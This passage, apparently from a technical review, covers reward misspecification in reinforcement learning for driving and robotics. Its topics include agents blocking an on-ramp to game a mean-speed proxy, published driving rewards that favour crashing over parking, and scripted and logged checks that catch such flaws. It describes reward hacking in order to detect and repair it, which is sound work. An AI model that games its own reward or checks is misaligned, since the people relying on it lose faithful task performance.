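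Adding can work better than multiplying if the agent has no easy way to exploit the sum. The nuPlan score includes an average of progress, distance from predicted collisions, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second agent on a reward that added these terms with the same weights. It scored 93.9 in replayed traffic, compared with 91.3 for the first agent, and 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 90.6. The second agent also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the gain.

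Under this reward, a parked car earns the full score on every term except progress, for a total of 11/16 (69%) of the maximum. In nuPlan, the agent rarely discovers this early in training because the car starts each episode at the recorded human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. In preliminary experiments with the same idea in CARLA, performance got worse because the agent could settle for not driving.

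### Does stronger training expose the flaws?

A weak agent may never discover a flaw in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They defined a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks and constructed nine flawed versions, called proxies. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards.

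Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task. The table shows where the true reward fell as networks grew, and where it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
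| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too small a weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
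| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. This happened with one of the four proxies that had wrong weights and four of the five that left out or replaced something the true reward measured. Nine cases are too few to establish a firm rule, but *Driving is a Game* found a similar pattern when it compared changing weights with removing terms.

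The clearest example is a simulated motorway with an on-ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaces commuting time with the mean speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the motorway clear and raised the mean speed, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

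A simple calculation shows why. Suppose $n$ cars drive at speed $v$ on the motorway and one car waits on the ramp. If it stays there, the mean speed is $nv/(n+1)$. If it merges and everyone then drives at $v - \delta$, the mean is $v - \delta$. Blocking the ramp is therefore better for mean speed whenever

$$\delta > \frac{v}{n+1}.$$

With 19 cars at 25 m/s, this happens if merging slows the traffic by more than 1.25 m/s. Suppose it slows the traffic by 2 m/s and everyone has 1 kilometre to travel. The mean speed is 23 m/s with merging and 23.75 m/s without it. If the last car merges, the 20 drivers take about 870 seconds in total. If it blocks the ramp instead, the 19 on the motorway take 760 seconds, plus however long the last driver waits, so blocking is worse once that wait exceeds about 110 seconds. Total commuting time keeps growing while the car is stopped, but the mean speed falls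 by no more than that car's share.

Pan and colleagues also tested other forms of capability. In the traffic task, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's accelerations. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, an agent whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement first improved on both rewards, then lost true reward as training continued. Tests of different network sizes had not revealed this flaw, so a reward that looks safe under one test may fail under another.

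Some of these results are less worrying than others. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true objective to be low cost, as it might be for a poorer patient. If the objective were health, the same result would be an improvement. In the other Riverraid task, larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score. However, some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start while time passed.

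Designers can't reliably spot a bad proxy by checking whether it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that the two were usually positively correlated, even where optimising the proxy did harm. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents at the start of training, and only the mean-speed proxy had a negative correlation.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Mean speed fits this definition well. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so data from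 ordinary traffic can't show what happens when they do.

They repeated the traffic experiment with five runs per method and measured the true reward as minus the total commuting time, in thousands:

| Training | Median true reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy (human-like driving) | −2.28 |
| Mean speed as the reward | −57.38 |
| Mean speed, with a penalty for departing from the base policy | −1.15 |
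| True reward | −0.93 |

Optimising mean speed gave a result about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The third row uses the most successful of several penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. The agent improved on human-like driving as long as it did not depart too far from it, so the proxy still contained useful information.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also found that agents trained on mean speed blocked the ramp. They suggest that many such failures occur because people misjudge how small rewards, or rewards for several objectives, add up over time. They then corrected the proxy rewards using simulated human preferences and trained agents on them for longer than before. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID-19 tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin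 task, which suggests that a corrected reward can still contain a flaw that only longer training reveals.

### Exploiting a reward and getting stuck

When Roach's reward was used with larger mini-batches, the car didn't drive at all on many routes, and by the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not to steer. It earned good rewards for position and heading but poor ones for speed. From the earlier results, one might have expected stronger training to produce more waiting at green lights instead. Unlike the ramp-blocking agents, whose behaviour earned a high reward, Roach was stuck in a behaviour that earned less than competent driving would have.

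Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make the updates smoother, so the agent is less likely to escape a poor local optimum by chance. Roach may also have had too few updates to recover. They enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as many steps between rounds of updates, so if the total stayed at 10 million steps, the agent made about 39,000 updates instead of 156,000. Fewer updates cannot be the whole explanation, because the CaRL reward improved under the same change.

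Training on Roach's reward can also fail because of the learning rate. In one experiment, Roach's driving score fell from 22 with the original PPO settings to 2 when only the learning rate was raised, to the value commonly used for Atari games. A very low driving score alone therefore doesn't show that the agent has found a loophole in the reward.

The agents' behavior at green lights seems to involve both kinds of failure. Many agents stopped waiting at green lights with further training, which suggests that waiting was a local optimum and that driving on earned more. The trained agents still slowed down before green lights, so slowing down may earn more under Roach's reward.

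Scoring a competent driver with the same reward function can show whether an agent is stuck or its reward is wrong. If the driver earns more than the trained agent, the agent is stuck, and better exploration or different training settings may help. If the agent earns more while doing the task worse, the reward is wrong, and better training will probably make the behaviour worse. By this test, the boat that circled in the lagoon was exploiting its reward, and the humanoid that stood still for 5,000 points was stuck.

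## How much crash risk do published driving rewards accept?

A designer can also calculate by hand the returns of a few chosen drives and compare them before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which Bradley Knox and four colleagues posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, does this for rewards from published research. One of its tests calculates how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn a higher return than driving.

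### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at the top robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They examined 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so they did this mostly by writing to the researchers.

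They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward gives hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 rewards were shaped |
| 2. Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 |
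| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
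| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The first check requires some judgement because few papers state a true objective separately from the hints. A typical hint was a penalty for changing lanes. Good drivers avoid needless lane changes, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 10 rewards examined in detail were shaped. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

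The fifth check is even more subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. Every reward lacked at least one of the eight attributes they looked for: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world.

### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car, and calculated both returns without discounting. They could make this comparison for nine of the 10 rewards. In the tenth task, a collision seemed to be impossible.

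| Task | Collision penalty | Return if parked | Return if it crashes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | None | 0 | 532,980 |
| CARLA, the simulator's original reward | 0.00002 | 0 | 501 |
| CARLA, the reward that Roach later adapted | 1 | 25 | 599 |
| CARLA, a roundabout | 10 | −50 | 602 |
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 674 |
| CARLA, choosing manoeuvres for a planner | 50 | −3,711 | 175 |
| CARLA, imitation followed by reinforcement learning | 100 | 0 | 16,900 |
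| Crossing a junction | 10 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −120 | −2,342 |

The crash earned more in the first seven rows. The racing game's result matters little, because racing games aren't expected to meet road-safety standards. CARLA's original reward gives 1 for each metre of progress, so the first half of a 1-kilometre route earns 500. Reaching 60 km/h adds 3. A crash that destroys the car and leaves it entirely in the other lane subtracts 2.00002, about what the car earns by driving two metres.

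In the planner task, the crash yields a higher total reward than parking, largely because the reward subtracts the difference between the car's speed and its desired speed. A parked car incurs this penalty for the full six-minute time limit.

These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length. The default route length is 1 kilometre where a paper gave too little information. The differences are so large that other reasonable assumptions would probably not reverse them.

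### Finding the indifference point

The junction and crowd rewards passed this test, but this shows only that they discourage crashes that are certain to happen. Real driving involves a small chance of a crash, so the third check finds how large that chance can be before parking earns more than driving.

It uses three outcomes, from worst to best: crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving safely. Suppose a car that sets out arrives with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $1-p$. The indifference point is the value of $p$ at which setting out has the same expected return as staying parked:

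$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash. The trip that ends in the crash covers another half of the route, so on a route of length $D$ the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) D.$$

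For the junction, arriving earns 0.8, so $p = (-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) \approx 0.835$. That is about five safe crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, which gives one crash every 0.11 kilometres. In the crowd, arriving earns −31, and $p$ is about 0.962. The car makes 25 safe trips of 40 metres for each crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the return of the crash in the crowd, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and so does its value of $p$.)

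Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for American drivers, based on crashes reported to the police. The estimates imply roughly one crash per 75,000 kilometres for a sober driver aged 16 or 17. For a drunk driver of that age, they multiplied the usual risk by 37, which implies roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest one, for the crowd, would still favour driving over parking at about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

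The comparison per kilometre somewhat exaggerates the gap between the crash rates the rewards accept and those of human drivers. Junctions and crowds are among the hardest places to drive, while the human figures cover all roads and omit unreported crashes. Even so, one crash for every five safe crossings would be unacceptable at any junction.

The result also depends on the penalty for staying parked. The junction reward subtracts 0.01 per step to make the car hurry, so a parked car loses 1 over the 20-second time limit. The same study allows 60 seconds at junctions where the view is blocked. If nothing else changed, the parked car would lose 3, $p$ would fall to 0.65, and the reward would favour driving even with fewer than two safe crossings per crash.

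An indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. An agent may drive more safely than its reward requires, because crashing still reduces its total reward. The survey also covers only research projects, most of them in simulators, so it provides no evidence about the cars that companies operate on public roads.

### One crash every P kilometres

A simple reward shows what sets the indifference point. Suppose the car earns 1 per kilometre, a crash costs $P$, and a parked car earns nothing. On a route of $D$ kilometres, arriving earns $D$ and crashing halfway earns $D/2 - P$. Setting the expected return to zero gives

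$$pD + (1-p)\left(\frac{D}{2} - P\right) = 0, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P}{D} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Putting this into the formula for the distance per crash cancels both the halves and the route length:

$$\left(\frac{P}{D} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\right) D = P.$$

Driving and parking therefore earn the same average reward when the car crashes once every $P$ kilometres. With a penalty of 10, driving earns more if the car crashes less than once every 10 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about 75,000 for driving to earn more only when the car crashes less often than a sober 16-year-old.

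The crash doesn't have to happen halfway. If the car has $c$ crashes per kilometre and covers $L$ kilometres on average before it arrives or crashes, its chance of crashing is $cL$. Its expected return is

$$L - P\,cL = L\,(1 - cP),$$

which is zero when $c = 1/P$.

Any clip that limits $P$ therefore limits the safety standard that the reward can express. Suppose a designer sets the crash penalty to 75,000 and the training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Progress rewards are far below 1 on each step, so clipping leaves them unchanged, but it reduces the crash penalty to 1. The standard falls from one crash per 75,000 kilometres to one per kilometre. Knox warns of the same problem in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, using a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If staying parked earns 0, the unclipped reward makes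 driving worthwhile only if the car arrives at least a million times per crash. After clipping to the same range, one arrival per crash is enough.

In principle, the designer can keep the clip and shrink the progress reward instead, because only the ratio between the crash penalty and the progress reward matters. With a maximum penalty of 1, the progress reward would have to be 1/75,000 per kilometre. At 10 m/s and 10 steps per second, that is about 0.000000013 per step, which is too small for a neural network to distinguish easily from zero.

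A reward function with a narrow range and a large reward for each step has the opposite problem. The reward that Roach later adapted stays between −1 and 1, and a car driving correctly receives 1 per step. At 30 km/h the car covers 83 centimetres per step, so the crash penalty of 1 equals the reward for driving that distance.

### What the lost future adds

In highway-env's rescaled reward, most of the deterrent to crashing is the future reward the car loses. That loss might also seem to make up for a low crash penalty in other reward functions.

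Whether a crash ends the episode doesn't affect the choice between driving and parking in the simple reward. If the episode continued after each crash, the car would cover the whole route and earn $D(1 - cP)$ on average. If a crash ends the episode, the car earns $L(1 - cP)$ on average. Both are positive, and so better than parking, when $c < 1/P$. With no crash penalty, driving is better than parking however often the car crashes.

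The lost future does matter when the agent chooses between two ways of driving. Let $V$ be the return it can still expect if it doesn't crash. The effective cost of a crash is then $P + V$, and a manoeuvre that gains a reward of $x$ but adds a crash risk of $q$ is worthwhile if

$$x > q\,(P + V).$$

Without discounting, a car with 10 kilometres to go has a $V$ of about 10. At 10 m/s and 10 steps per second, the car earns 0.001 per step, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ even an endless drive has a $V$ of only 0.1, the reward for 100 metres. Knox points out that at these settings a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for 10% of its value and one 46 seconds ahead for 1%.

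Suppose overtaking gains the car 10 metres, or a reward of 0.01. The largest crash risk at which it should still overtake is:

| Crash penalty $P$ | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 75,000 | 1 in 7.5 million |

Termination alone therefore deters only very reckless manoeuvres. In Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL reward, a collision subtracts 1 and a complete route earns 100, so nearly all of what an agent loses by crashing early is the reward for the rest of the route.

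*BXRL* (2026) describes an agent that made this kind of trade while learning to drive on a simulated motorway called HighJax. In the first million training steps, it learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By 4 million steps, the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to speed up and began to collide more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the additional collisions took away.

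When future rewards are negative, ending the episode at a collision can instead encourage crashes, as in the SUMO project. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal without hitting pillars. Its reward subtracts the distance to the goal and a constant on every step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the version without an extra safety term ended up with a 100% collision rate. The paper does not give the cause, but the same incentive would explain it. The designers then let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for each step it spent inside one.

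A training setup can also remove future reward without ending the episode. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a car where it is if it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. The car can make no further progress and becomes an obstacle for other cars.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from driving?

The main objection to these tests is that a penalty large enough for real roads could prevent an agent from learning to drive. At a penalty of 75,000 per crash, a beginner that crashes every half a kilometre loses about 150,000 per kilometre. Staying parked would score better, so the agent would learn to do that and get no practice at driving.

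*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that agents in the simulator GPUDrive can freeze on the road instead of heading for their goal when collisions incur a penalty but don't end the episode. To prevent this, it recommends giving enough positive reward early in training and adding more random exploration. Another option is to end the episode at a collision without an explicit penalty. The agent then loses only its chance of reaching the goal, so its estimates of future reward cannot become too low.

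Knox and colleagues agree that an agent could get stuck this way, but they don't think the reward should be lenient as a result. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or using explicit and rigorous shaping. They also note that the penalty an agent can tolerate depends on how well it drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too low later. The true reward describes the task and should not change as the agent improves.

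The proposed solution is to set the true reward so that it reflects the risk people would accept on the road, then start training with a smaller collision weight and gradually raise it to its true value. The smaller weight is a form of shaping. Once the weight reaches its true value, the agent is maximising the true reward, so the shaping no longer affects which policy is best.

Such a schedule could use the formula $L(1 - cP)$, under which driving remains worthwhile as long as $P$ is below the distance the agent currently covers per crash. A beginner that crashes every 0.5 kilometres still earns an average of 0.5 per kilometre with a penalty of 0.25. When it crashes only once per 100 kilometres, the penalty can rise to 50 without reducing that average.

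Knox and colleagues did not test this, and the last stages would be hard. At 10 m/s and 10 steps per second, one crash per 75,000 kilometres is one per 75 million steps. An agent that met this standard would crash about four times in 300 million steps, the length of CaRL's longest run in CARLA. Each crash would subtract 75,000 from a return that is otherwise around 0.1, and losses this rare and large make a critic's training unstable. Designers can stage dangerous situations more often, but then a kilometre in the simulator no longer carries the same risk as a kilometre on the road.

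### Tuning by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, adjusted the terms or weights, and repeated this until the agent drove satisfactorily. This may explain why the survey found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them.

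Designing a reward by trial and error may fit it to one algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, and the extra training may change the agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching an agent changes their understanding of the task.

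Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested these concerns in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They also studied a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

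One study compared 5,196 reward functions under different training settings. A function's rank under one discount factor or learning rate correlated only weakly with its rank under another (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings). One function produced a total score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8.

They also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for this task. In the hardest layout, the best policy under 53% of the submitted rewards did not do the task properly. Of the 22 participants they could test for overfitting, 15 (68%) had tried and discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

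The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, which earns 0.3 per step.

The same mistake could explain the low crash penalties in driving, although the study tested only one grid world. In the roundabout reward, the car collects a speed reward of up to 5 points 125 times before it crashes, so the crash penalty of 10 is small compared with the total, even though it looks severe next to the reward for a single step.

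### Driving rewards since the survey

More recent reviews suggest that designers still build driving rewards similarly. Delavari and colleagues found that collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for leaving the lane centre were among the most common in about 100 CARLA papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current rewards are typically weighted sums, and warns that too many terms make tuning harder and can obscure the main task. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real driving. None of these papers repeats the crash test, so they give no newer count to compare with the seven out of nine.

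Some recent papers give enough numbers to estimate roughly how much crash risk their rewards accept. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has a simple reward and a complex one, and both give 2 for reaching the goal. Suppose each trip ends in either arrival or a collision, a parked car earns nothing, and the other terms are negligible. With the simple reward's collision penalty of 0.5, driving is better than parking if the car arrives on more than 20% of its trips. With the complex reward's penalty of 3, it must arrive on more than 60%, which still allows almost two crashes for every three arrivals.

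In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) use a collision penalty that increases with speed. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and a penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$ for hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second. During training, they draw $C$ at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the network as an input, so one network learns both careful and careless driving. Even with $C = 1$, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. If the waypoints were a full kilometre apart, a car that had one such crash every 8 kilometres would still do as well as a parked car.

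In this design, a vehicle collision ends the car's run only if $C$ is at least 0.5. With $C = 0.49$, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 0.98 from the reward and the car drives on. Raising $C$ to 0.5 increases the subtraction only to 1, but the car also loses all the reward it could still have earned. This tiny change in the weight therefore greatly increases the effective penalty, although by the earlier calculation it hardly changes the crash rate at which driving and parking are equally good.

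Trial-and-error reward design has also continued and is now partly automated. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write the code for a shaped driving reward, aiming to maximise the trained car's success rate. This separates the shaped reward from the measure of success, as Knox and colleagues recommend. But if success means only completing the task, a car that crashes scores zero, the same as a car that never sets out. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked if there is any chance of arriving, however high the risk of a crash.

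## How can a designer find and repair these flaws?

A designer can find many of these flaws before any training by writing short scripts for unwanted behaviours and calculating the reward each would receive. Knox and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared a parked car with one that crashes halfway. Earlier failures suggest other behaviours to script, such as circling, crashing at once, or staying just outside a penalty's threshold.

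### Scoring scripted behaviour

Suppose a car has 60 seconds to reach a goal 300 metres away and makes one decision per second. The draft reward has five terms:

- 0.1 for each metre by which the car gets closer to the goal, with a floor at zero
- 10 for arriving, which ends the episode
- −5 for a crash, which also ends the episode
- −1 for each second spent less than 2 metres behind another car
- −0.3 for each second

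A competent run goes straight to the goal at 10 m/s. It earns 0.7 per second for 30 seconds and 10 on arrival, for a total of 31. The table compares this run with seven scripts. The last column uses a repaired reward, which has no floor on progress and a crash penalty of 50. The circle is 100 metres around, and the goal is outside it.

| Script | Draft, no discounting | Draft, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | Repaired, $\gamma$ = 0.99 |
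|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 31 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| The same, 2.01 m behind another car | 31 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 150 m the wrong way, then to the goal | 37 | 23.2 | 9.2 |
| To within 10 m of the goal, back 150 m, then to the goal | 37 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Circling for 60 s | 1 | 1 | −13 |
| Parked for 60 s | −18 | −13.6 | −13.6 |
| Crash halfway | 5.5 | 5.5 | −33.6 |
| Crash in the first second | −5.3 | −5.3 | −50.3 |

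The draft rewards an immediate crash more than staying parked, can reward a detour more than the direct route, and does not penalize tailgating. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the late detour still beats the competent run but the early one does not, so a designer who scored only the early detour would wrongly think the floor harmless. Varying each script's distances and speeds is therefore worthwhile, and it takes very little computer time.

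The repair fixes the detours and makes both crashes score lower than parking. It does not fix tailgating, which needs a penalty with a wider margin. The reward also still favors driving when the risk of a crash is far too high. Driving earns more than parking even for a car that crashes on 66% of its trips, according to the indifference formula from the previous section.

Walking robots need different scripts. Holding the joint targets constant makes the robot stand still, and switching off the motors makes it fall. An older controller can supply the competent run. If there isn't one, the designer can write down a plausible sequence of positions, speeds and contacts and score that, because the reward can be computed from those numbers without a controller.

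### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories (complete records of what an agent did). The designer then ranks the same pairs by their returns, using the reward function and discount factor under test. The coefficient is

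$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

A designer might rank five of the scripts above, from best to worst, as the competent run, the late detour, tailgating, parking and the immediate crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the draft reward puts seven of the ten pairs in the same order as the designer, reverses two and ties one, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.53$. The repaired reward raises it to 0.74, and its two remaining errors both involve tailgating.

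The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a reward can score well despite a serious error. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so it ranks above the parked car. Someone who considers that crash rate unacceptable would reverse this ranking, but they disagree with the reward on only one of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is still 0.67. The parked car would rank higher only if a crash earned less than −90.

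Unlike some earlier measures, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does not need a "true" reward function for comparison. Potential-based shaping also doesn't change it when all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states and have no time limit. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for the grid world with food and water described earlier. With the coefficient, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents, and 82% preferred having it. The study was small, covered one toy task, and had participants select rewards rather than write them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps the formula and extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them.

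### What to log during training

Scripts cover only the behaviour that a designer has thought of, so training needs monitoring too. A rising return shows that the agent is collecting more reward, but the behaviour that produces it may not be what the designer wants. It helps to log each reward term separately, the total before clipping, the share of steps on which a clip is active, and how episodes end. The designer also needs a measure of the intended objective that is not part of the reward.

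Suppose a walking robot trains with a floor of zero on its total reward, and the log contains these averages per second:

| Quantity | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the command | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Collision penalties | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Other penalties | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Total before the floor | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Total after the floor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
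| Share of steps at the floor | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Test walks without a knee contact | 20% | 45% | 15% |

The total reward after the floor is applied, which training maximises, rises throughout. But between the middle and the end of training, the total before the floor drops below zero and the robot hits its knees more often. The penalties have grown mostly on steps where the floor cancels them, as with the jerky gait described earlier.

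With the whole log, a designer can see that the better options are to shrink the penalties until the total reward seldom reaches the floor, or to replace the floor with a survival bonus. A designer who saw only the return would keep training, and one who saw only the knee contacts would probably raise the collision penalty, which the floor could cancel again.

Software can check for some of these patterns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off when an agent's average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 but it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. The alarm needs a suitable measure of success. Two of the test tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, reward running and have no threshold for success, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. Returns were around 2,000, so the alarm went off at every check, although nothing was necessarily wrong.

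### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty sets a price, and the agent pays it whenever breaking the rule earns more. For a motor that overheats above a certain torque, a designer may prefer to set a limit. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, enforce limits by taking away future reward. On each step they calculate

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

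Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst recent violations. The designer chooses $p_i$, the largest $\delta$ that limit $i$ can produce. Training then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$, as if the episode had ended with probability $\delta$. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

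Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and exerts 4.5, exceeding the limit by 1.5. If recent violations have peaked at 3 newton-metres above the limit and $p_i = 0.25$, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 1.5/3 = 0.125$. If the robot's expected return from this step on was 80, the violation reduces it by 10. If the robot repeats the violation for ten steps, later rewards shrink to 26% of their value.

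Because $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation, a robot that badly exceeds one limit loses nothing more by slightly exceeding another. The floor on a total reward has a similar effect.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set more than 60 limits for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. They treated collisions of the knees or body and hard footfalls as hard limits, with $p_i = 1$. For the rest, $p_i$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

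| Method | Sum of rewards | Time with a joint above its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, an earlier method for enforcing limits | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with every limit hard | 0 | – |

An untrained robot nearly always breaks some limit. If every limit is hard, it loses all its reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

The trained controllers also worked on the real robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body in 79% of attempts. It did worst when walking sideways on stairs, succeeding in only 42.5% of attempts, because it often did not step onto them. When Chane-Sane and colleagues replaced the reward for following the commanded speed with a limit on how far the robot could deviate from it, success on this task doubled to 85%, perhaps because standing still now broke that limit. Torque violations also rose, from 0.5% to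 1.7% of the time across all obstacles.

The method needs only a few extra lines of code, and designers can state limits in physical units instead of tuning weights. But the robot can still choose to break a soft limit and lose $\delta$ times the reward it can expect.

### When breaking a limit reduces a penalty

This scheme depends on rewards being positive. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 for its task on one step and loses 0.5 for using too much power, a net reward of −0.3. If it breaks a limit and $\delta = 0.5$, the reward becomes −0.15. The violation halves the robot's loss on that step and, if later rewards are also negative, halves those too.

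Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and note that any reward with a lower bound can be made to meet this condition. One way is to add a constant, but this changes how much an agent loses when its reward stops, as the highway-env example showed.

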